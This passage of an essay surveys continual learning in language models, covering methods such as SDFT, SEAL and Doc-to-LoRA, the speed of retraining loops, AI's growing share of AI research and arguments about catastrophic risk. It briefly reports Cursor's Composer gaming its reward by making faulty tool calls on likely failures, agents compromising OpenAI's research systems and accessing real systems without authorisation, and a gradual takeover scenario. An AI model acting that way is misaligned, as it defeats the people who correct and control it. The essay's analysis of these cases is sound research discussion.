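Models often draw better conclusions from information in their context than from information trained into their weights, which is where skills belong according to Premise 3. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its context or as fine-tuning data. For example, if the information was that blicks are heavier than dapes, the test was whether the model could conclude that dapes are lighter than blicks. The model usually drew such conclusions when the facts were in its context, but often failed to after fine-tuning. There were exceptions, such as when the reversed fact belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

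The researchers also found that fine-tuning generalised much better if the model, with the facts in its context, first spelled out their consequences and the developer added these to the training data. For the accountant, the training data would include "June is in the first quarter" and "the annual accounts close on 31 March" as well as the original correction.

SEAL, a method that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in June 2025, trains a model to write such data for itself. A model with 7 billion weights reads a passage and writes out what follows from it. The software fine-tunes an adapter on this text, then tests the model with questions about the passage, without giving it access to the passage. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes that way of writing more likely. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone and 47.0%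 after training on its own writing, slightly more than after training on text from the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the model learned one passage after another, it increasingly forgot the earlier ones.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described in January 2026, uses the context more directly. The same model acts as a teacher, with a worked example in its context, and as a student, without the example. The student writes an answer, and the software adjusts the student's weights so that its probability for each token moves closer to the teacher's. If the teacher gives "April" a 90% chance and the student gives it 10%, the student's figure rises. Since both start out as the same model, their other predictions are mostly the same, so training disturbs less of what the student has already learned. A 7-billion-weight model learned three skills in turn this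 way without losing the earlier ones. A 3-billion-weight model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, because it learned too little from its context to be a good teacher.

Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, adapts a model to a document without training at the moment of use. A second network reads the document and produces an adapter for the main model in a single pass. Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues had trained this network so that the main model, with the adapter but without the document, would answer as it would with the document in its context window. With such an adapter, a main model with about 2 billion weights could find a hidden piece of information in texts more than four times as long as its context window.

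Self-distillation and Doc-to-LoRA share a limit, because in both cases the teacher is a model reading its context. They can store in the weights what the model already understands when it reads, but they don't directly give it an understanding it lacks. If Byrnes is right that models can't use a set of new, interrelated concepts from the context, copying the teacher won't put those concepts into the weights. But when these methods work, they make learning within a session more valuable, because what the model learns in a good session can be turned into a lasting skill.

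All of these models are small. Transformer cites an estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the Llama model that Nested Learning altered. Self-distillation and adapters are the closest to being used in leading models because they don't change the architecture, and Google already sells adapter training for Gemini. Titans and Hope would require a new architecture and a new way of serving it.

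### Eight methods on the same model

Experiments with different models and tests are hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, nearly always on the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The methods come from four families:

- GEPA and ACE change only text, GEPA the model's instructions and ACE a playbook of advice.
- Ordinary fine-tuning and a version of SDFT train the weights on given answers. In this version, the teacher is the model as it stood after the previous stage, which keeps the student close to its earlier behaviour.
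- GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer a question several times and makes the better answers more likely, while SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress context. Cartridges trains a small store of keys and values that the frozen model reads before its input, and In-place TTT updates some weights on each input and then resets them.

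The researchers distinguish change in space, when the model is given a new subject, from change over time, when the task stays the same but the world changes. To test the first, they trained the model on using software tools, then on finance and then on biology, with 500 examples of each. To test the second, they used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They also used annual company reports from 2015 to 2020, from which the model had to predict whether the company's share price would rise over the next 30 days.

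| Change | Which method did best | What happened to others |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | SDFT, the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Changed facts | GEPA, with 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, though its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average without a matching loss; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
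| Slowly changing markets | SDFT, with about 62% on future years | GRPO and GEPA got worse on future years; ordinary fine-tuning stayed near chance |

The paper concludes that text-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. Changing the text brought the fastest improvements, but they were the least lasting, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiments with GEPA. This supports a weak form of premise 3, but no method of changing the weights worked in every setting either. The version of SDFT that preserved old skills also made new facts harder to learn. GRPO was better at learning facts, but it reinforced wrong answers when the reward depended on share prices, which are a very noisy signal.

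Some of the differences are too small to rank the methods. Each stage tested 50 changed facts, so GRPO's average gain of 1.6 points is less than one fact. The last test on a future year uses only 50 company reports, from 2020. A score of 62% on it means 31 correct answers, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time. GEPA also chose its instructions by their score on changed facts in the validation set, which may have made its results look better than they should.

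Many of the "changes" in the Wikipedia data were only differences in formatting. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, SDFT and SDPO no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. But SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning barely taught the model the new facts. The reinforcement learning methods, SDPO and GRPO, did help with changed facts. Both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, though the model still got most of these facts wrong.

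A learner also has to give up some of what it knows. In the café network, losing the old weight is the right result if the price of coffee has gone up. An assistant that never forgot last year's tax rate might keep using it. The paper calls a failure to update selectively "catastrophic memorizing." *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) questions the field's common assumption that a lifelong learner should come as close as possible to a model trained on all its tasks at once. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also argues that researchers concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

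In a final experiment, an agent carried out chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Here, both added text and updated weights improved results. ACE's playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model completed no chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it, after which it completed 40.0% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The fine-tuning data came from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so the small model learned by imitation, not from its own experiments.

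### Can context reduce forgetting?

If a model could identify which situation a training example came from, training might change only the weights relevant to that situation. Suppose coffee costs 3 euros in one café and 5 in another. If a network stores the price of coffee in a single weight, training it on the first café's bills and then on the second's changes that weight from 3 to 5, erasing the first price. But if the other items on a bill identify the café, and each café's bills activate separate connections, training on the second café can leave the first café's connections unchanged.

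Chan presented new results on this hypothesis in 2026. She proposes that in-context learning lets a model infer its current task more accurately, which makes more targeted weight updates possible. An earlier experiment with a different kind of network makes the mechanism plausible. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025), one component inferred the current task from the input and used this to control a recurrent network, which kept performing well on all the tasks it had learned. An ordinary recurrent network that received the name of the task as an extra input still forgot, so the task information has to control which connections the network uses. It is harder to know whether this happens on its own in a large language model, which must infer thousands of overlapping, unlabelled tasks.

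In-context learning can also suffer from interference, as the experiment with the two languages showed. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which the information about the old task stays in the context but the new task's examples change how much it contributes to the answer. Suppose the context includes an example from each task, and an input of 1 should give 2 in the first task and 4 in the second. A system that weights the two examples equally answers 3, which is wrong for both tasks. More examples of each task reduce random error but don't remove this conflict. According to the analysis, interference is worse when the tasks are more similar. Inferring the task therefore matters for learning in context as well as in the weights.

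### Can models teach themselves new concepts?

Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could develop useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, for example by open-ended self-distillation. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he adds that if such a system worked, the learning would come from the code that assembles the data and runs the training. Its success would count against his forecast but support premise 3, because the system would have needed weight updates.

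Two papers from November 2026 seem to challenge his doubt, because in both of them a model changes its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, give the details of the 27-billion-weight model, described earlier, that edited itself and became better at mathematics. The model used no gradient descent. It read its graded answers, inspected its own activations, wrote code to change the weights and compared its answers before and after. One of its tools weakens whatever a weight matrix W contributes in a chosen direction u by a fraction α:

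W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

If the output is (3, 4), the direction is the first coordinate, and α is 0.5, then the new output is (1.5, 4). Of the four sizes of the same model tested, only the largest, with 27 billion weights, improved itself. The model with 9 billion weights fell from 47.5% to zero after editing itself.

The improvement seems to come mostly from stopping the model from repeating itself. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens, and after the edit it answered. Ending the repetition lets the model make better use of the mathematics it had already learned, but doesn't teach it any new mathematics. The model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten some of the weights with noise. The diagnosis is impressive, but this repair also restores an old ability.

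Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Self-WSP* with a model of only 0.8 billion weights. One edit changed 16 numbers and raised the model's accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems from 7.0% to 24.2%. At 32 bits each, those numbers hold 64 bytes, about as much as one line of text. That is far too little to teach the model much mathematics, so it must already have had most of the ability and been failing to use it.

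The small model showed little understanding of its edits. It often changed whichever part of the network came first in the list, and its stated reason for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." A program that made random edits under the same rules did as well on easier problems, scoring 32.8% to the model's 31.9%, but did worse on harder ones. Most of the improvement came from a fixed outer loop that tested the edits and kept the ones that seemed to help. In both papers, people also supplied problems with known answers, so neither system was closed in Byrnes's sense.

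Systems that train on a single hard problem offer better counter-evidence. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For the hardest problems, it generates a huge number of variants, tries to prove them and updates its weights on what it learns before returning to the original. In 2024 it solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an open-weights model with 120 billion parameters while it worked on one open problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, improved on the best known results for several problems, including one that Erdős posed.

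In both cases, updating the weights on the system's own attempts led to results the system had not found before. This is close to what premise 2 describes, and it involved a much larger model than the Titans and Hope experiments did. But a program could score every attempt. When a critic cited a system that relied on the proof checker Lean, Byrnes replied that people made progress in mathematics long before they had such software. It is also hard to tell whether the new weights contained new concepts or only better ways of combining old ones.

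A fairer test would give a group of models several rounds to develop an unfamiliar subject and train on their own work. The researchers would then delete all the notes and test whether the trained models could solve problems that the original model could not solve even with the notes. Success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's doubt. One of his critics expects that small changes to current methods, such as occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning, will be enough.

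### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Early in 2026, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. By December, no leading developer appears to have announced a general assistant that makes lasting updates to its weights from ordinary use. The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store text. As late as 19 November, Fan and colleagues began their paper by describing a language model as something developers train once and freeze. Unless a company is keeping such a system private, the prediction was wrong in the strict sense of continual learning.

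Douglas's word "satisfying" can be read in a weaker sense, since an assistant that keeps good notes and gets a more capable model every few months might satisfy many users. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Liu sets a stricter standard. He thinks a system that learned at a human level would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Eko did some of this on its island by writing files, but no one has shown a system that does all of it in its weights.

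The answers to *Perspectives on continual learning* also depended on what counts as success. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use but would have given 65% for working prototypes, even if cost, reliability or security prevented their wide use. Another expected to wait 10 to 15 years.

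## How much does the speed of the learning loop matter?

Even if an assistant's weights stay fixed during use, lessons from its sessions can reach the weights of a later model. The developer has to select instructive sessions, train a successor on them and release it, which takes weeks or months and a good deal of human work. Some critics of fixed-weight models accept that the models learn from deployment in this way, but object that they learn only as fast as the company can train them. They say a general intelligence would run an experiment, absorb the result and begin the next experiment by itself, at machine speed.

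### The length of one turn

The time that one turn of the learning loop takes has three parts:

loop time = experiment + update + redeployment

The experiment includes waiting for the result. The update changes the model's weights to reflect the result, and redeployment means testing the changed model and putting it into service. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later, so suppose that the update and redeployment together always take 60 days.

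Consider a model that is learning to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Each experiment takes one minute, because the model only has to run a short program and read the output. Between one update and the next there is time for

60 × 24 × 60 = 86,400 experiments

if the model runs them one after another. The weights are the same for all of them, so the last experiment can build on the earlier ones only through the context and the notes. A person who practised for 60 days would also sleep 60 times, and her brain would probably use those nights to consolidate the day's lessons. If notes are a poor substitute for weight updates, as premise 3 implies, the model loses a great deal by waiting.

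A model might instead plan field trials of a new kind of wheat. Each trial takes about 180 days, and the update brings the whole loop to 240 days, only a third longer. After 720 days, this model would have completed three trials, and a learner that updated its weights instantly would have completed four. The model could also easily keep the results of three trials in its notes.

The next table compares the 60-day update with a two-hour one, which at least one commercial product has achieved.

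| Length of one experiment | Loop time with a 60-day update | Loop time with a two-hour update | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 days | 2 hours | 714 times |
| 1 day | 61 days | 26 hours | 56 times |
| 30 days | 90 days | 30 days | 3 times |
| 180 days | 240 days | 180 days | 1.3 times |

The timescale argument is therefore strong for programming, mathematics and computer games, where experiments are quick, but weak for agriculture or medicine, where experiments can't run faster than the biological processes they study.

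Release dates are only a rough guide to the real delay. If the developer stops collecting data 30 days before each release, a lesson that just misses the deadline takes 90 days to reach a released model. But a company's own researchers can use a model before the public can. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff used such models in their research. Anthropic's internal cycle is therefore probably shorter than the one its customers see.

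### Is the developer part of the learner?

A defender of present systems can reply that critics should treat the developer and its models as one learner. The model alone doesn't update its weights, but the combined system does. It runs experiments, keeps the results in the weights and builds each version on the last, so it meets the first three premises and the fourth doesn't apply to it.

This reply would count too many things as intelligent. A car company learns from accidents and redesigns its brakes, but nobody concludes that the car is intelligent. Dupoux and colleagues say AI "outsources" its learning to engineers. If the combined system is generally intelligent, those engineers may be supplying the part of the intelligence that is in dispute. The reply becomes more convincing as the models take over the engineers' work, and developers have begun to measure how much of that work the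 models now do.

Another reply is that periodic retraining is already a slow form of continual learning. A new model might arrive every 50 days and inherit its predecessor's notes. The interval could then shrink to a week, a day and finally an hour. With hourly updates, the system would keep the last hour's events in a temporary store and regularly work the lessons into its weights, much as the hippocampus and neocortex are thought to do. Most people would call this online learning, or something so close to it that the difference hardly matters. The system never changes in kind as the interval shrinks, so the 50-day cycle differs from the hourly one only in speed.

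This seems right as a point about definitions. But shortening the interval from 50 days to an hour also divides the experience available for each update by 1,200. If one firm's sessions yield 12,000 useful examples in 50 days, they yield ten in an hour. So an hourly update for a single firm would need a much better way of learning from few examples, which the critics say is missing. The developer can get more examples by pooling the sessions of a great many users, but then hardly any of the data in an update comes from any one firm.

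### Retraining every two hours

Cursor has built the pooled version for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Rolling out a new version of Tab and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Most other providers train on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labellers, and release a named model every few months.

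In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model therefore learns to suggest something only when the chance is above 25%.

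Cursor has a mathematical reason to keep its learning loop fast. The training method estimates how a small change to the weights would affect the reward, and the estimate is correct only if the data come from the current model. After each update, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one and see how people respond to it.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, if both models had the same number of opportunities to make them. Tab had mostly learned when to show nothing, which is a useful lesson but one about programmers in general.

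Each cycle covers roughly 30 million of Tab's requests. A firm with 100 programmers who each made 1,000 requests a day would need about 300 days to produce as many. It might need fewer requests, because its programmers probably have habits in common, but the comparison gives some idea of how much Cursor's speed depends on its size.

In March 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The software collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and checks that the new version hasn't become worse on a set of tests. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the edits that lasted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.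 These gains are modest. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy enough to require large batches.

People also had to keep repairing the loop. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make faulty calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff discovered both behaviours and changed the rewards. A loop that runs in five hours can evidently still depend on human judgement, and a shorter cycle gives people less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

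The experiments are also getting longer. Users usually react to an edit within an hour of Composer suggesting it, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours before a user looks at the result. Each reaction will then be more informative, because the user is judging finished work, but there will be fewer reactions.

Testing can slow the learning loop more than training does. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. Each one goes through offline tests, a trial among GitHub's own staff and a live comparison on users, so the company produces candidates much faster than it could responsibly release them.

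### Does one firm's experience reach the next model?

The short essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* explains why even frequent releases might not teach a model a particular job. Midtraining is a stage of training between a model's initial training and its final tuning. In the essay's example, a developer releases a new model every month and adds successful programming sessions to each one's training. This would improve the model's general understanding of how things work, which the essay calls the "world model". It would not give the model the "world state", meaning the current state of the job at hand, which exists only in the temporary keys and values that the model computes from its context.

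In an accounting firm, the world model would include how to check an invoice. The world state would include that three invoices are in dispute and that the client's finance director has just resigned. By the time a monthly release came out, the dispute might be over. The essay concludes that monthly retraining could produce very powerful programming agents but could not automate whole jobs.

The distinction is useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow without an argument against notes. A list of disputed invoices fits easily into a file. The judgement that an accountant develops over years with the same clients fits less well, and a general release doesn't hold it either, because the developer trains one model for everybody. Cursor was still doing this in its five-hour cycle in March 2026. Jackson and colleagues were exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, but they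 reported no results. Faster general releases would therefore make the model better at accounting, but not at working for this particular accountant.

### What nobody can replay

In his mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks why models had improved so slowly at using ordinary websites, even though a computer can easily check whether the right item was ordered, just as it can check whether a program works. He argues that programming tasks are easier to repeat. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature, let them all try to add it, and reinforce whatever worked. But the developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them.

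Developers get around this by building imitations of websites and office software, which takes a lot of labour. Patel expects that models will build these imitations themselves once they are better at programming, and that progress will then be rapid. But nobody can build a faithful imitation of a court case, an election or a new company. The real outcome may take years to arrive, and the model can't go back, change one decision and see whether the outcome changes.

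The number of repetitions needed can be very large. Suppose that a new campaign strategy raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which would be valuable. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, a learner that saw only who won would need about 1,600 campaigns with the new strategy and 1,600 without it. An agent could run that many trials in a good simulator, if one existed, but no candidate runs in that many elections. A human campaign manager learns from much more than the final count. She notices how a crowd responds to a speech, why volunteers leave and which rumours spread, and she understands these things partly from her experience outside campaigns.

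Whether fast updates matter more than learning from few examples depends on how long each example takes. A hypothetical fast system updates its weights instantly but needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, while an efficient system needs only five but takes 60 days to update after each. If an example takes one minute, the fast system learns the skill in about 17 hours and the efficient one takes 300 days. If an example takes 180 days, the efficient system needs a little over three years and the fast one almost 500. In politics and business, where examples can take months, Patel therefore has good reason to care more about learning from few examples than about update speed.

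The AI companies answer that a model can be very inefficient during training, which happens once, and still learn efficiently within each of the billions of sessions that follow. If enough practice on repeatable tasks teaches it to learn this way, it won't need to replay an election. Patel regards this as an open question and asks whether such a model, placed in Texas politics in 1948, could give better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson could give himself.

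His evidence against it is weak. He cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to use long ones, and infers that skills from short tasks might not carry over to long ones, but he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for it, though only for very short games.

Unlike a campaign manager, a developer can also observe many attempts at once. If its model works in a thousand young companies, the developer can see a thousand outcomes in the time that one founder sees one. The companies would differ in countless ways, so it would be hard to tell which of the model's decisions mattered, but there would still be far more outcomes than anybody learns from today. Patel estimates that between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and he calls it a waste that this work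 does almost nothing to improve the model. Much of that waste is deliberate, however, because many firms don't want a supplier to train on their data.

### How much of the loop do people still run?

If the models are taking over the developer's work, the objection that the learning really belongs to the engineers weakens. Anthropic has tried to measure this by rating its research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated 26% of its AI research and development work at AL4 in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which means that the AI at least did large pieces of the work under close direction.

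None of the work was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into service. A system would have to do almost exactly this to close the learning loop by itself. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack messages and other internal records, so the figures depend a good deal on how it classified those records. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company has also promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

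OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how long the company's research agents run with how long its researchers work. The agents' total was lower until June 2026, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than before.

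The agents did very little high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to expand or stop a project. In the summer, after agents compromised the company's research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. So the people in the loop slow it down, but they can also stop it, and removing them would remove that ability.

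The parts of the loop that AI doesn't do limit how much it can speed up. Suppose a 60-day cycle consists of 45 days of programming and experiments and 15 days of human review. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the cycle takes 4.5 + 15 = 19.5 days, about a third as long as before. Even if that part took no time, the cycle would still take 15 days. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

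AI's share of the work is therefore an unreliable guide to how much research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point about public tests. In 2024, AI systems given the original code and data could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score. Even this impressive gain doesn't show how quickly the next model will arrive.

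METR came closer to measuring the speed. It studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

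Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Some of the gap may exist because the newest models had had little time to affect the benchmark trend. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey by Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that METR's own research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

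The benchmark figure has weaknesses too. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR gave a wider plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and considered its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration highly uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, and it took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned in January that nearly all evidence of this kind depends on what the companies choose to release.

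## What does the argument imply about catastrophic risk?

If a model depends on its developer for new skills, it may seem that only the developer can make it dangerous. The University of Bath made a similar argument in *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release about a study of language models. It said that because the models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, they pose no existential threat, meaning a danger that could kill everyone or permanently end people's control over their future.

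### What the study tested

Sheng Lu and colleagues at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt wanted to explain emergent abilities, which large models have and smaller models of the same type lack. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If abilities can appear this suddenly, a developer might train a larger model and find that it can plan a cyberattack.

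To test whether in-context learning could explain these abilities, Lu and colleagues gave models 22 tasks without examples in the prompt. The models came from four families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall from training, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and skill with language explained what the models could do, and that the models had not developed a new ability to reason.

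The university went much further, calling the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and saying that larger ones were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who took part in the study, said it would be premature to regulate AI because of perceived existential threats. Tom's Guide, in *Don’t worry AI won’t kill off humanity*, repeated the claim that the models can't teach themselves dangerous new skills. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful. She said the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of the thinking skills behind certain threats, but that this did not mean AI was no threat at all.

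### Why the conclusion went too far

The experiments investigated where a model's abilities come from, but the danger depends on which abilities it has. A model that needs three examples to plan a cyberattack can still plan one if an attacker or a web search supplies them. The university also said that models need explicit instructions to master new skills, but a person who wants to cause harm can provide those instructions.

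The models were already old in 2024, since GPT-3 dates from 2020. Berti and colleagues question whether the findings still apply, because later models do far better on tasks that seem to need reasoning. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. A low score on a reasoning task in 2024 also would not have shown that people could control the model or its successors.

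Tayyar Madabushi has since defended a narrower claim. In the October 2026 version of *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) argue that a language model extends patterns from its training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns it uses. They limit this claim to models that only read and write text. They exclude agents and models with tools, such as an assistant that runs programs and keeps notes, because feedback, stored information and outside computation can greatly change what a system can do.

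Even if the 2024 findings held for every model, the inference would also need the premise that only a system that gains new skills after training can cause a catastrophe. This is false of technology in general, since a nuclear weapon can cause a catastrophe without learning anything. It is also doubtful for AI, because a model may already have a dangerous skill when training ends. If its developer discovers the skill a month after release, that is as much a surprise as if the model had learned it that month.

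### Does a catastrophe require lasting learning?

Nesov doubts that a model could master a game like chess in one session, but he thinks AI systems without continual learning could still take over. He believes AGIs of this kind, built from language models and reinforcement learning, would be in an excellent position to do so. The takeover might be mostly peaceful, with people gradually losing influence until they could not regain it.

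Nesov also thinks that such systems could probably build more than 400 terawatts of data centres by 2050 without any continual learning. That is more than a hundred times the world's current average electricity generation of about 3.5 terawatts. He doesn't show how he got this figure, and it is best read as a sign of how much he thinks fixed-weight systems could do.

A sceptic could reply that a takeover would be a long contest against people who learn. AlphaStar's opponents studied its habits between games, and defenders could likewise look for a weakness that every copy of a model shared. The weakness would remain until the next release unless the copies could work around it with their notes. This is a good reason to think fixed weights would be a handicap, but its size depends on how long the harmful project takes. A cyberattack may be over in hours. Making a dangerous virus might take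 months of laboratory work, but human accomplices could do that work and remember the results. Only a plan that lasted for years would clearly need the system to keep learning, and by then the developer would have trained several new models.

In 2026, agents from more than one developer accessed real computer systems without authorisation during evaluations, when a model's weights normally stay fixed. These incidents were far from a takeover, but they are direct evidence that an AI system can take harmful, unauthorised actions without online learning.

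General intelligence isn't necessary for a catastrophe either. A system that was excellent at finding flaws in software and poor at everything else would fail Patel's test of office work and score badly on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Attackers could still use it to shut down hospitals or power stations. The argument about online learning therefore applies mainly to one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI system outmanoeuvres humanity over a long period by mastering things that were not in its training.

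### Does a missing ingredient buy time?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that this kind of catastrophe must be far away if it requires a new approach to AI, or "paradigm". He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he expects to wait nine more years for an advance of that size. He dates modern deep learning to about 2010, so the same rule gives 16 more years for an advance that large.

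These are middle estimates. A simple formula that fits them says that if the last such advance was t years ago, the chance of waiting more than s further years is

t / (t + s)

For t = 9 and s = 3, the chance that the advance does not come within three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it does. For t = 16, the chance that it has come reaches 25% after 16/3 years, or a little over five. Alexander therefore concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25% chance that the paradigm will be developed within three to five years. He adds that the delay between invention and use could be short. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computing power to scale up the next idea quickly.

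This estimate depends heavily on which past advance one chooses. If the missing advance is as large as the multi-layer network of 1967, which is also on Alexander's list, the formula gives a 25% chance that it arrives within about 20 years. If it is only as large as the chain of thought of 2024, also on the list, that falls to about eight months. The formula also predicts the arrival of some major advance, which may not be the one that AGI needs. If AGI needed two separate advances, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time would be about 6%. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually of AI researchers, will make progress faster than the formula predicts. Even so, his estimate implies a 75% chance of waiting longer than three to five years, so a missing ingredient may well delay AGI, but the delay is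 too uncertain to justify ignoring the risk.

*Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the book's warning applies to superintelligence however it is built, and that the field is good at overcoming obstacles. For example, people used to object that language models could think only in a single pass, but the models now write and revise long chains of reasoning. This refutes the claim that the limits of language models make superintelligence impossible, but it doesn't help predict when superintelligence might arrive, because solving one problem is little evidence of when researchers will solve another. Catastrophic forgetting, for example, has been a known problem since 1989.

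### Would a breakthrough be abrupt?

Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers what would happen once a method for online learning was found. An overhang is a built-up stock of unused resources that one invention could suddenly put to use. Knoche argues that today's models already have vast knowledge in their weights and can learn quickly in context, but that nothing connects the two. The data centres also exist already. If a method of updating weights worked at full scale, models could start to build up skills over days or weeks of work, and their general ability could rise sharply.

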